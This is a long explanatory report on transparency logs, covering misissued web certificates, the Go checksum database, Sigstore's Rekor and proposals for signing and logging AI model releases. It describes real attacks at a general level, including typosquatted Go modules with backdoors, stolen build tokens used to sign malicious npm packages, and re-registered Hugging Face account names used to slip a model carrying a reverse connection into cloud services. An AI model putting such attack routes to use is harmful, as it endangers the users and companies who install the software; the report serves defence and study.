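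Perincic's report for the company, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, gives Fina's reasons. Since June 2019, Fina's rules had allowed test certificates in the production system without specifying what names they could contain or when staff should revoke them. Its internal checks sampled customers' certificates and left out test certificates by oversight. Staff turnover had been high and training poor. Fina had also been issuing certificates without a linter because it had trouble connecting one to its software.

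Unmitigated Risk argues that auditors should have caught at least one of the 13 certificates over time. It mentions that some audits review roughly 3% of the certificates a CA issues. Even a random 3% sample would probably have missed all 13, since the chance of that is 0.97 to the power of 13, or about 67%. Fina's sample could not have caught any of them because it excluded them from the start.

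Fina was slow to answer questions and apologised for a long pause. By December 2025 it had withdrawn the exception for test certificates and installed ZLint, the linter from *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*. These changes should prevent certificates for private addresses and for names containing spaces, but they wouldn't prevent one for 1.1.1.1, which is a valid public address that belongs to someone else. Fina also disclosed that it kept one category of certificate, used by payment companies under EU law, out of the logs. Outsiders can't check any of the 33 valid certificates in that category.

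At the Croatian supervisor's request, Fina hired a Prague firm that had never audited it before. The auditor inspected Fina in January 2026 and delivered its findings on February 10. By March Fina had completed all nine items on its list of remedies but hadn't filed the report that closes a case. Microsoft was the only big browser or operating-system maker that trusted Fina. Neither Cloudflare's account nor the ticket records any penalty from Microsoft beyond the emergency block.

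Microsoft's software may eventually make such certificates harder to use. Since June 2025, Windows has received a monthly list of recognised CT logs for checking certificates, according to Microsoft (2025).

### Two cases from autumn 2026

In September 2026 attackers targeted the organisations that run the country endings .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). By changing the address records, they could convince a CA that they controlled any domain with one of these endings. They obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no fault with the CAs, whose checks worked as designed. The certificates were still misissued, because the owners of the domains had not agreed to them.

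The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 that the attackers had obtained between September 22 and 27. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* cautions that nobody has reproduced the count. Most of the certificates in each attack came within about 90 minutes, so an owner who read alerts once a day would have seen them only after the attackers had what they wanted. Twelve were for Google and YouTube domains, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). (That is a news site, separate from the forum where the Fina case surfaced.)

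Google wrote on October 6 that it had learned of the hijacks the week before, which was within about two weeks of the first certificates. It didn't say how it found out. It blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and got the CAs to revoke them, then searched the logs for certificates issued for other victims' domains and blocked those too. This gave some protection to a small company in Ghana that had never heard of CT, at least for visitors using Chrome.

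The second case began with an error in how eMudhra, an Indian CA, generated keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of eMudhra's subordinate CAs from their public certificates. A forger could use any of those keys to sign a certificate for any site. The flaw had existed since April 2025. On October 17, 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne proved it to the root programs by signing the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys.

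Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight eMudhra intermediate CAs that day, Apple followed on the 19th, and Microsoft on the 20th. *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* (Arghire, 2026) reported the block the next day. By October 25, eMudhra was leaving the global certificate business, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026). Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) still listed the case as open on November 10.

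Nobody reading the logs could have found this, because the logs contained no trace of it. But the lack of entries helped show whether the keys had been used. Browsers that enforce CT would have refused a forgery without SCTs, and no log contained a certificate signed with any of the eight keys during those 18 months. So, unless some logs were dishonest, nobody used the keys against people browsing the web with Chrome, Edge, Safari or Firefox. The DigiNotar investigators had no record they could trust in this way. Many other programs accept unlogged certificates, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against those.

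### Where detection fails

| Case | Who noticed | How | Time from issue to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2015 | Google | Its own log monitor | Days | Compulsory logging |
| Symantec, 2017 | Ayer | A search of the logs | Not published by SSLMate | All major platforms withdrew trust |
| Certinomis, 2018 | Ayer | An alert from a log monitor | Not published by SSLMate | Mozilla withdrew trust |
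| WoSign, 2015 | Outsiders testing or using its service | Flaws in its checks | About a year until the public knew | All major platforms withdrew trust |
| jabber.ru, 2023 | The service's operator | The attacker's certificate expired | Up to six months | No CA at fault |
| Fina, 2024–25 | Members of the public | Entries in the logs | 561 days | Revocation, a new audit |
| Country endings, 2026 | Google | Not disclosed | Up to two weeks | Blocking and revocation, no CA at fault |
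| eMudhra, 2026 | A researcher | Working out the keys | 18 months | Blocking, eMudhra left the business |

A misissued certificate leads to action through the logs only if five things happen in turn:

1. Logging: the certificate gets into a log. This step could have failed for jabber.ru and Fina, where unlogged certificates would have worked on most of the software involved.
2. Reporting: a monitor reads the entry and returns it when someone looks up the name. The backlogs and parsing faults at crt.sh, Censys and others belong here. None of the cases in the table failed at this step, as far as anyone knows.
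3. Alerting: a message reaches the subject. It failed at Cloudflare, whose system ignored numeric addresses, and at jabber.ru, whose operators weren't watching.
4. Recognition: someone sees that the entry shouldn't be there. Cloudflare's staff had too many entries to go through.
5. Response: someone revokes or blocks the certificate and deals with the CA. Cloudflare mishandled two reports in a row, and WoSign kept quiet about what it had learned.

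Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the five steps works nine times out of ten, independently of the others. All five then work about 59% of the time. Improving only one step, for example by making the logs more trustworthy, can raise that to at most 66%.

When the owner of a name misses a misissued certificate, outsiders can catch it, but only if it looks wrong to someone who doesn't own the name. In Fina's case outsiders recognized the problem and raised the alarm, and a mailing list post got a response after a report to Cloudflare's official channel had not. The misissued certificates that people have found in the logs were for google.com, example.com, test.com and 1.1.1.1. Any specialist knows these names and can see that they don't belong at an obscure CA or in a batch of tests. The address 2.2.2.2 is less well known, and Kunz spotted its certificate only after people had started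 looking at Fina. The names at jabber.ru meant nothing to outsiders and the certificates looked like any others, so no outsider noticed them.

Once someone has found one bad certificate, the logs make it much easier to find the rest, as happened with Symantec, Certinomis, Fina and the country endings. Before CT, the CA itself was often the only source of this information. In 2014, after a break-in at an Indian CA, the CA's parent body could find only four rogue certificates, while Google already knew of others.

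### The cases that nobody found

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed. It leaves out any forged certificate that the domain's owner overlooked until it expired, and any that never entered a log. The share of misissued certificates that get caught is therefore unknown, and it can't be calculated from the table.

The delays in the table are probably too short as well. An incident enters the record only when someone finds it. If an attacker obtained a certificate in November 2026 and it took as long to find as Fina's, nobody would hear about it until May 2028. The record will therefore always undercount slow discoveries for the most recent years.

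No one seems to have published a systematic count of who discovers CA incidents, though one would help a little. Serrano and colleagues collected more than 1,300 instances of CA misbehaviour and studied 379 in detail. They recorded the type of fault, its cause, the year, and whether the CA itself had disclosed the incident. The most common causes included software bugs and failure to follow the rules, according to Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates*. Forgeries were rare. Sectigo's *New TLS Certificate Incident Research*, a podcast by a CA, reports that 12 of the 379 incidents (3.17%) involved known rogue certificates and 18 (4.75%) involved possible ones.

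The party that discloses an incident is not always the one that discovered it. Fina's report gives its source of disclosure as "Self Reported", although members of the public had found the certificates and Microsoft had written to Fina about them. A researcher who relied on that label would count the case as a CA catching its own mistake. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends* (Abbott, Blasio and colleagues, 2025) classifies 597 reports from Mozilla's tracker, covering incidents up to December 2021. The classifications are based on the CAs' own descriptions, so they may have the same weakness.

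The logs are also a biased sample of certificates. Serrano and colleagues cite earlier work by Gasser and others, who looked for faulty certificates in internet scans and in the logs, and found a lower rate in the logs. Logging was mostly voluntary then, and the CAs that took part were perhaps more careful than the rest. Compulsory logging has since removed much of this difference for the web, but probably not for software that never requires an SCT.

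The logs also deter some attacks, because attackers expect to be exposed. Unmitigated Risk fairly points this out in CT's defence, but nobody can count the deterred attacks either.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will reduce how long a misissued certificate can be used. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will drop to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Unmitigated Risk notes that Let's Encrypt and Google already limit certificates for numeric addresses to between about six and ten days, and argues that requiring this would have cut the exposure in Fina's case from months to days. That is true of each certificate, but Fina's staff issued twelve, and an attacker with access to a CA can keep requesting more. Each new certificate adds a log entry, which gives the owner another chance to notice, and an attacker who forgets to renew gets caught, as jabber.ru's attacker did.

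## Who watches the logs of software packages

Most programs contain packages, bundles of code that other people publish for reuse. Programmers' tools download them automatically, so an attacker who gets bad code into a popular package can reach thousands of machines. Two transparency logs cover some of these packages. The Go programming language's checksum database records what each package contains, and Rekor, part of the Sigstore project, records who signed a file.

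### How Go fixes the contents of a package

Go programmers call a package, or a group of packages released together, a module. A module's name is usually the web address of its code, such as github.com/example/mod, and each release has a version number. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a public server that would list a hash for every publicly available version. When a programmer adds a module to a project, this happens:

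1. The go command, the tool that builds Go programs, downloads the module, normally from a proxy that Google runs, and computes its hash.
2. It looks in the project's go.sum file, which lists the hashes of modules the project already uses. If the version is there, the two hashes must match, and the check ends.
3. If the version isn't there, the command asks the checksum database. The database recorded the hash when someone first used that version, and it gives every later user the same one.
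4. The command checks that the entry is in the log's signed tree.
5. If the hash in the log matches the download, the command writes it into go.sum and carries on. Otherwise it refuses the module.

The first use of a version therefore locks its code permanently. If an intruder later changes the code behind the same version number, the download fails. Authors don't need to manage keys, and users don't need to do anything. The check is also stricter than a browser's, because a browser accepts a log's promise to publish a certificate, while the go command requires proof that the log contains the entry.

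As with certificates, the log doesn't judge its entries, so a malicious module gets a hash like any other.

### Who watches Go's database

When the Go team launched the database, The Go Blog said that outside auditors could hold it accountable and that the team hoped the community would run them. Andrew Ayer of SSLMate has run one since 2020. His Source Spotter reads the whole log, checks that its tree heads are consistent, and looks for versions with more than one hash. On February 15, 2026, its *Checksum Database Auditor* page showed 50,138,204 entries, no backlog, no inconsistent tree heads and no versions with more than one hash. In 2020, the certificate logs on Apple's list took in that many records about every five days.

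Source Spotter also supports gossip, which browsers never adopted. The go command keeps the latest tree head on the user's machine, and the user can upload it with one command. Source Spotter then reports whether the tree head is consistent with what others have seen, or that the check is pending. It publishes any inconsistent tree head as evidence.

Since 2025 Ayer has also checked whether some of the entries match the source code. The go command sometimes downloads and runs a newer toolchain, which is the Go compiler and its companion tools. The database lists a hash for each toolchain, but a hash can't show whether Google put a backdoor in the program. So the Go team made every toolchain since version 1.21 byte-for-byte identical no matter who builds it from the source code. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) on agwa.name, Ayer describes how Source Spotter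 downloads the source of each new toolchain, builds it and compares the hash with the one in the log. By October 2025 it had matched all 2,672 toolchains.

Google runs the same check and publishes a report, but as Ayer points out, that doesn't help anyone who suspects Google. His own check is limited too, because the source files he downloads have no entries of their own in the log, so Google could in principle send doctored source to Source Spotter alone. He publishes the files' hashes so that others can compare them. Even when the check finds a match, the published source code could still contain a backdoor.

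Only a domain's owner can tell whether a certificate entry is genuine, but anyone with a computer and enough time can check a Go entry by repeating the build, without the publisher's help. This works only because the Go team did the unusual work of making builds repeatable.

For ordinary modules, someone still has to ask the author. GopherWatch, a free service by the freelance developer Mechiel Lukkien, sends an email when a new version of a chosen module appears in the log, typically within 30 minutes. Subscribers can follow one module or everything under an address. GopherWatch can also notify another program, according to Transparency.dev's *Go module notifications with gopherwatch.org, and more!*. On the project page, Lukkien describes himself as short of time and asks readers with time to spare for help.

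At least one group of authors does watch. Geomys, a company of professional Go maintainers that also runs certificate logs, subscribes to GopherWatch to catch unauthorised versions of its own modules. Geomys is unusual, because clients pay it to maintain this code and its staff includes Valsorda, who helped design the database.

### Keeping the alerts quiet

A package author who gets an email about every release soon stops reading them. Mozilla and Cloudflare had this problem with certificates, and Ayer thinks nearly all the records in Go's database are legitimate. In October 2026 he published a solution, which he explains in *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026) on agwa.name.

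The author installs a small program that creates a private key. After tagging a release, the author runs the program, which computes the module's hashes from the author's own copy of the code, signs them and sends them to Source Spotter. Source Spotter then leaves that version out of the author's feed. If the author does this every time, the feed stays empty until somebody else publishes a version. An intruder who takes over the author's GitHub account can't keep a new version out of the feed without also stealing the key.

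If releases were signed in the usual way, every user would have to know the author's key and check it, and Ayer guesses that few people do. Here only the monitor needs the key, so the key is easy to replace.

The alert still comes after the malicious version is public. Ayer thinks Go gives authors time to react because its tools don't update modules to the newest version by default. A project generally gets a new release only when somebody asks for it, directly or through another module. A planned feature will let projects wait before accepting new releases. Geomys already avoids tools that update modules automatically, partly because those tools bring in new versions before anyone has had time to find an attack.

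### Fake names in an honest log

Both services match a module's exact name or the beginning of its address, so an author gets no alert about a module with a slightly different name. Attackers have used this gap for years at a time.

In November 2021 someone published a malicious copy of BoltDB, a database module. The real module is at github.com/boltdb/bolt and the fake was at github.com/boltdb-go/bolt, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious software supply chain attack targeting Go ecosystem*. The fake gave the attacker remote access to any machine that ran it. The security company Socket exposed it more than three years later, in February 2025.

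The attacker had replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version, but Google's proxy kept serving the malicious original. Valsorda's *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* argues that the problem was GitHub's website, not the proxy, which some commentators blamed for keeping the original. The website doesn't check the code it displays against the log, so programmers who reviewed the module there read code that the go command would not have installed. Valsorda has built a viewer that shows the files from the proxy, but it doesn't yet check them against the log either.

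A longer deception ended in May 2026. The module shopspring/decimal does exact decimal arithmetic, and more than 38,000 known projects import it, according to Socket. In 2017, someone registered shopsprint/decimal, with a "t" in place of the "g". Its first seven releases were clean, according to VPNCentral's *Go Typosquat Used One-Letter Package Mistake to Hide DNS Backdoor*. Version 1.3.3, released in August 2023 minutes after version 1.3.2, contained code that asked a server for commands every five minutes and ran them. It went unnoticed for about 33 months, according to daily.dev's summary of Socket's research.

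The log certainly contained the fake module's name once version 1.3.3 was in use, and had contained it since the database opened or soon after if anyone had downloaded the module by then. A reader could have compared every module name in the log with the names of popular modules and flagged those that differed by one letter, as phishing hunters do with certificates. But until August 2023, that reader would have found only a harmless copy with an odd name. To catch the attack, someone had to keep watching the module after the first check and read the code of its eighth release.

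### The 2026 flaws in the go command

The log could not protect against flaws in the check on the user's own machine, and the Go team fixed three of these in 2026.

The first flaw, from May, was in how the go command checked downloads. The command asked the database for a module's hash and rejected the download if the hash in the reply differed, but it didn't require the reply to contain a hash for that module. Tenable's *CVE-2026-42501* gives the Go project's explanation. A proxy may pass on the database's replies, which it can't alter because the database signs them. But a malicious proxy could send a tampered module with a blank reply, or with a genuine reply about some other module, and the command would proceed as though it had checked the download. The tampered module could even be a Go toolchain, which the command would then run.

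Coopersmith's *Go 1.26.6 and Go 1.25.13 are released* (2026), posted to a security mailing list on August 13, passed on the Go team's announcement of the other two vulnerabilities. Valsorda had reported the one that looks more serious, CVE-2026-56865, which lets a malicious proxy work alone. The go command fetches the log's tree in blocks of hashes called tiles. It should check each tile against the one above it, up to the signed root, but in some cases it didn't, so a proxy could forge up to two tiles.

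The eight-entry tree from the start of this account shows roughly why that matters. To pass off a false entry 6, a proxy needs hashes that lead from that entry to the signed root, and it can't find any. But suppose the client receives the lower hashes in one tile and the upper hashes in another, and never checks that the h5678 computed from the lower tile equals the h5678 in the upper tile. The proxy can then fill the lower tile with hashes that match the false entry and leave the upper tile unchanged. The lower tile matches the false entry and the upper tile matches the signature, even though the tiles don't match each other.

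Exploiting the third flaw, CVE-2026-56864, requires a dishonest database and a dishonest proxy working together. The command accepted hashes in the database's reply that the log had not authenticated. OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, marks every earlier version of Go as affected, so the flaw may be as old as the check itself, about seven years.

The Go team wrote that evaluating the log could not reveal either August attack. The log would have held the true hash of the true module, and GopherWatch would have had nothing unusual to send the author. In the case of the forged tiles, the only false record was in the victim's own files. The tree head was genuine, so even a victim who uploaded it to Source Spotter would presumably have got the answer "consistent".

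Those files can reveal the attack. The Go team told users to delete their go.sum files and any module copies stored in the project, then rebuild go.sum with a fixed version. A colleague on the same project using an honest proxy might also have noticed the attack, because the genuine module would not match the false hash in the shared go.sum.

The announcement reports no actual attacks. Users of Google's proxy would have been exposed only if Google, or an attacker impersonating the proxy, had sent the forged data. A misissued certificate for the proxy's address might have been enough to impersonate it.

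The check on the user's machine is meant to stop code that isn't in the log, and it failed three times. People reading the log guard against a different attack, in which the bad code is in the log. The fake BoltDB was one such case, and it had passed the check on every machine that installed it.

### How Rekor records a signature

Go's database says what a module contains but not who published it. Sigstore's log does the reverse job for many kinds of software. Its users don't keep long-lived signing keys, which are easy to lose or leak. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) sets it out, signing works like this:

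1. The signer logs in with an existing account, or an automated build system identifies itself, and receives a token, a short signed message vouching for that identity.
2. Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a one-time certificate for a fresh key. Unlike a web certificate, it names an account or a build process, and it expires within minutes.
3. The signing tool signs the file with that key and has no further use for it.
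4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate.
5. A user's tool later checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and the entry in Rekor.

The tools can also sign an attestation, which is a statement about a file, such as which source code and build system produced it. The package collections Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central adopted Sigstore attestations between May 2024 and January 2025, and NVIDIA began signing AI models this way in July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*.

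Rekor doesn't record how a file reached its user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two package collections, the signatures are identical, so Rekor can't show which collection a copy came from.

### Who watches Rekor

For years, almost nobody watched the logs of software packages. Sigstore's log, Rekor, began taking entries in January 2021. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University runs a monitor that checks that the log remains append-only. This is an auditor's job and doesn't include checking whether a signature was authorised.

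A program called rekor-monitor was built to watch Rekor, Sigstore's log of software signatures. In 2025 its supporters asked the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, for $96,000 to pay for 320 hours of work on it. According to their request, *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, the program was not ready for production and its maintainers had no time for it. The applicants wrote that "a signature present in an unaudited log adds little value". They also knew of nobody comparing Rekor with the separate log that Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, keeps of the certificates it issues.

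They got the money, and *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, published by Trail of Bits in late 2025, describes the result. The security firm fixed reliability problems, added support for Rekor's new version and made the program easy to run as a scheduled job on GitHub. A maintainer lists the identities to watch, and the job can check the log every hour and report new entries that use them. As a next step, Trail of Bits named a hosted service where maintainers could subscribe to alerts, as they do at GopherWatch.

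No such service seems to have opened in the year since. In August 2026 Sigstore's *Rekor* page still described identity monitoring as a work in progress that supported a limited set of identities, though the page may be out of date. Searching has also become harder. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in October 2025 that the new version of the log had no search index, because the old index had been a best-effort service. Sigstore planned a replacement with results people could verify, which would address the problem of search services silently leaving out certificates.

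The log itself is better developed than the monitoring of it. The new version has supported witnesses since November 2025, and Google's security team publishes a searchable copy for researchers. But *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) says that the copy is meant for aggregate questions and that software producers should monitor the log directly.

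### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The malware apparently stole passwords and keys, and it spread to over 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

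SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for build systems, explains how the attackers did it. They exploited a badly configured build process on GitHub, planted files in its cache and read the build system's login token out of memory. They used the token to sign through Sigstore as TanStack. The attestations were cryptographically valid, and nothing in them distinguished the malicious packages from genuine ones. SLSA adds that the build system didn't meet the isolation requirements of the security level some reports had credited it with.

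Anyone else reading Rekor would have seen TanStack's build system signing TanStack's packages. TanStack's maintainers could have recognised the releases as unauthorised, because they knew whether they had released anything that day. If they had run rekor-monitor hourly, they could have had an alert within about an hour. I infer this from how the program works, and it assumes that they would have told this alert apart from those for their real releases. A list of authorised releases like the one Ayer built for Go would have helped, provided the key was kept off the build system that the attackers controlled.

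There seems to be no published case in 2025 or 2026 of someone first catching a malicious package by reading Go's database or Rekor. People mostly catch them by examining the packages themselves. Joe Desimone of the software company Elastic describes building a system to do this in 2026, after criminals stole many publishers' passwords in a series of thefts. The system watches package registries for new releases, compares each with the previous one, and has an AI model judge whether the changes are malicious.

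Go's log makes scanning more useful, even though the scanners don't need to read the log. Every user of a version gets the same code, so if one company finds that a version is clean or contains a backdoor, that finding applies to everyone who uses it.

### Easier to read, harder to sell

Go's database is much easier to watch than the certificate logs because it has far fewer entries, a single operator and one hash for each version. It is also clearer whom each entry concerns. A module's author generally knows when a new version is due, whereas Mozilla couldn't tell which of its own staff had requested a certificate.

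Hardly anyone earns a living from watching the logs of software packages. SSLMate sells certificate monitoring but offers Source Spotter free, as a service to the Go community. GopherWatch is one freelancer's project, and rekor-monitor needed a grant. Red Hat is a partial exception because it has built rekor-monitor into a product, but that product watches customers' private Rekor logs.

The money goes to companies that scan the packages themselves. A likely reason is who bears the harm. A bank has a budget and suffers directly when someone forges its website's certificate. The author of a popular module is often a volunteer, and a malicious release harms the companies that install it. Those companies pay to learn whether a package is safe to install, which depends only partly on whether its author approved the release.

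## What has been built to log AI model releases

Developers release an AI model for others to run by uploading its weights (the numbers learned in training) and a few smaller files to a hub such as Hugging Face. Downloading these files carries risks similar to those of downloading software packages. *Position*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, names several, including an attacker replacing a model with malware and a developer training a model on poisoned data. As a remedy, it proposes Sigstore, whose log, Rekor, already records software signatures.

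### What an entry would contain

A log of model releases would need to record at least five things. The last column of the table is an inference from how certificate and software logs work.

| Field | What a false entry might look like | Who could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A release signed in another developer's name | That developer |
| Hash of the weights | A second hash for a version that already has one | Any reader of the log |
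| Base model (the one this model was adapted from) | A lightly changed copy presented as new work | Sometimes the maker of the original |
| Training attestations | A dataset the developer didn't use | Whoever ran the training |
| Date | A release dated earlier than it happened | Any reader, if the log writes the date |

The log has to write the date itself because a publisher could backdate a release, as the Chinese CA WoSign did with certificates.

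*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Whoever makes a claim signs it, and the reader decides whether to believe the signer. If a claim turns out to be false, the reader can stop trusting the signer. This deters lying only if somebody finds out, and a log helps by preserving the signed claim.

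### How the signing tool works

The main tool for signing models uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, introduced in June 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* had announced version 1.0 of the tool, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. A publisher who runs it sets off these steps:

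1. The tool computes a hash for every file in the model, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. It can hash very large files in portions, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. It puts the list into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
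3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's own key, a company certificate or one of Sigstore's one-time certificates.
4. If the publisher chose Sigstore, it records the signing in Sigstore's log.
5. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file that travels with the model. The model's own files stay as they were.

A user's copy of the tool checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. One changed byte in any file makes the check fail. With a Sigstore signature, the tool also checks a proof that the log contains the entry, according to CERN's *model-signing 1.1.1*, a copy of the tool's documentation. The user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect, so someone who has been fooled about the publisher's name will enter the wrong one and the check will succeed.

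A signature does not show what happened to the files before the publisher signed them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Users should check the model again just before loading it.

Step 4 is optional. Google (2025) gave the public log as a reason for using Sigstore, since it would let anyone audit signatures on malicious files. But a publisher who signs with a private key or company certificate doesn't have to log anything, and the user's tool still accepts the signature. Browsers made certificate logging work by refusing certificates without SCTs, but the signing format has no such rule, so someone who stole a company's key could sign a malicious model without leaving a public trace.

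### Who signs, and who watches the entries

The largest documented user is NVIDIA, which says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. Users download NVIDIA's certificate from the company's server and check the signature against it. The instructions don't involve a public log, so they don't give outsiders a list of what has been signed with NVIDIA's key.

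NVIDIA's signature identifies a model's publisher, which isn't always its developer. For example, one of the signed models is a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed.

Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, has tried a different arrangement, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The author uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle vouches for the author's account, obtains a short-lived Sigstore certificate, signs the model and stores the signature beside it. Sigstore's log records every signing.

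This puts Kaggle in much the same position as a CA, because it could sign in any user's name, by mistake or after a break-in. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true if the publisher signs before uploading, with an identity the hub doesn't control. At Kaggle, an author's main protection against the hub would be the log entry, which helps only if the author sees it.

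*A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, an older version of the tool's documentation on PyPI, tells signers to watch the log for their own identity and refers them to the monitor Sigstore was then developing. Neither NVIDIA's account nor the one about Kaggle mentions anyone doing this. Authors on Kaggle seem especially unlikely to, because the signing is invisible to most users, which OpenSSF counts as an advantage, and people who don't know that a log has entries in their name have no reason to ask for alerts.

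### Recording how a model was made

A signature on the finished files doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Two research prototypes try to record that, but they are designed to guard against opposite threats.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel Labs, is meant mainly to protect against companies that rent out computers for training. It runs each stage of the work inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's operator out. A program there hashes everything that enters and leaves the stage and signs a record with a key the hardware generated. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace the finished model back to the original data. The records go into an extended version of Rekor, along with reference hashes for the files and software that should have been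 used.

In preliminary tests of adapting two small existing models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and caching cut the time for checks by up to half. Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues say trusted hardware doesn't yet support those processors well. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how much training time Atlas would add for a leading model.

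Atlas leaves the checking to "verifiers", who might be users, sellers or regulators. A verifier writes down what it expects, such as which company trained the model and with what software, and checks the records against those expectations. The design assumes that the verifiers and the log's operator are honest. Atlas would need something like witnesses before people who distrust the operator could rely on its log.

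*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), a project at Ghent University, treats the computing platform as trusted and the developer as untrusted. The developer submits a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but can't run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an AI bill of materials that lists them. This design gives developers less freedom, because the prototype can train only certain simple kinds of model.

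Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of a four-minute one. The tests didn't vary model size, though, and a large model takes longer to hash.

To check a record, a user sends it to the platform, which tests it against its own signature. The developer decides whether to make the record public. There is no log yet, and Vandendriessche and colleagues list Sigstore and Rekor as future work. They also suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would give users some reason to trust it. Even then, an outsider could discover that the platform had signed a false record only after someone handed over a copy.

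The Ghent team deliberately left out trusted hardware. They argue that it ties users to particular chips and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's versions. They would still like to add it later, because it would let developers run their own code without being able to falsify the record.

### A registry that signs what it distributes

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), by Alan McCann of Mashin, is about how a file reached its user. It covers packages for building AI workflows, not model weights, but a model hub could work the same way. The publisher signs a package. The registry checks the signature and the publisher's right to use the name, then adds its own signature. The customer's installer keeps a fingerprint of the registry's key and rejects any package whose name is in a reserved group if a different registry signed it.

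Checking a package with four small components took one to two milliseconds, but model weights would take much longer. The paper's program hashes 100 kilobytes in 31 microseconds, so at that speed, hashing the 131-gigabyte Llama would take about 40 seconds, or less if several processors shared the work.

Software checks the package at every installation, so nobody has to remember to do it, but it assumes the registry is honest. The paper assumes that no attacker can break into the customer's private registry or steal a signing key, yet DigiNotar suffered a break-in of that sort. The system also has no way yet to cancel a stolen key.

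A transparency log would address part of this, but the paper postpones it until the public registry holds more than 1,000 packages. McCann argues that the signatures already show who published and who distributed a package, and that a log would add proof that the publication was publicly witnessed. The delay saves work, but a log is easiest to watch while it is small. One person could read a thousand entries, while the people who run crt.sh struggle with billions. Packages released before the log opened would have no public record unless the registry added them afterwards.

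### The reused account names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the name of the account that published it and the name of the model itself. Many programs download models by that full name alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name.

A model's name can end up pointing to a stranger's model in two ways. In the first, the owner deletes the account and the model with it. Programs that use the model stop working until a stranger registers the account name and uploads a new model under the old name. In the second, the owner first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company merger, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirect stops and the stranger's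 model takes over without users ever seeing an error.

Unit 42 tested the attack on Vertex AI, a Google service that lets customers run Hugging Face models. Vertex AI still listed several models as verified although their publishers' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that would open a connection back to them. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed their code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names a stranger could claim.

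Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now looks for orphaned models every day and blocks them on Vertex AI. Unit 42 says the underlying risk remains. It mainly advises users to pin models, which means requesting an exact version by its identifier so that a replacement doesn't load. *SANS Stormcast Friday, September 5th, 2025*, a security podcast from the SANS Internet Storm Center, repeated the advice, and its host, Johannes Ullrich, said users couldn't do much else except stay alert.

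A watched log might not have caught this. If signatures verify only an account name, the new owner of the name could get a valid signature, and the log would show an ordinary release by a known publisher. The original owner, who would normally recognise a false entry, has closed the account and may no longer exist. A monitor could still flag a release signed with a different key under a name that had been inactive for a year, provided the log recorded enough to tell the two owners apart. It would have to alert those who depend on the model, such as the companies that list it in their catalogues. Google's daily scan already does something like this without a log.

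A user who has pinned a version is safe without a log, but a log would help later users who have no earlier hash to compare with.

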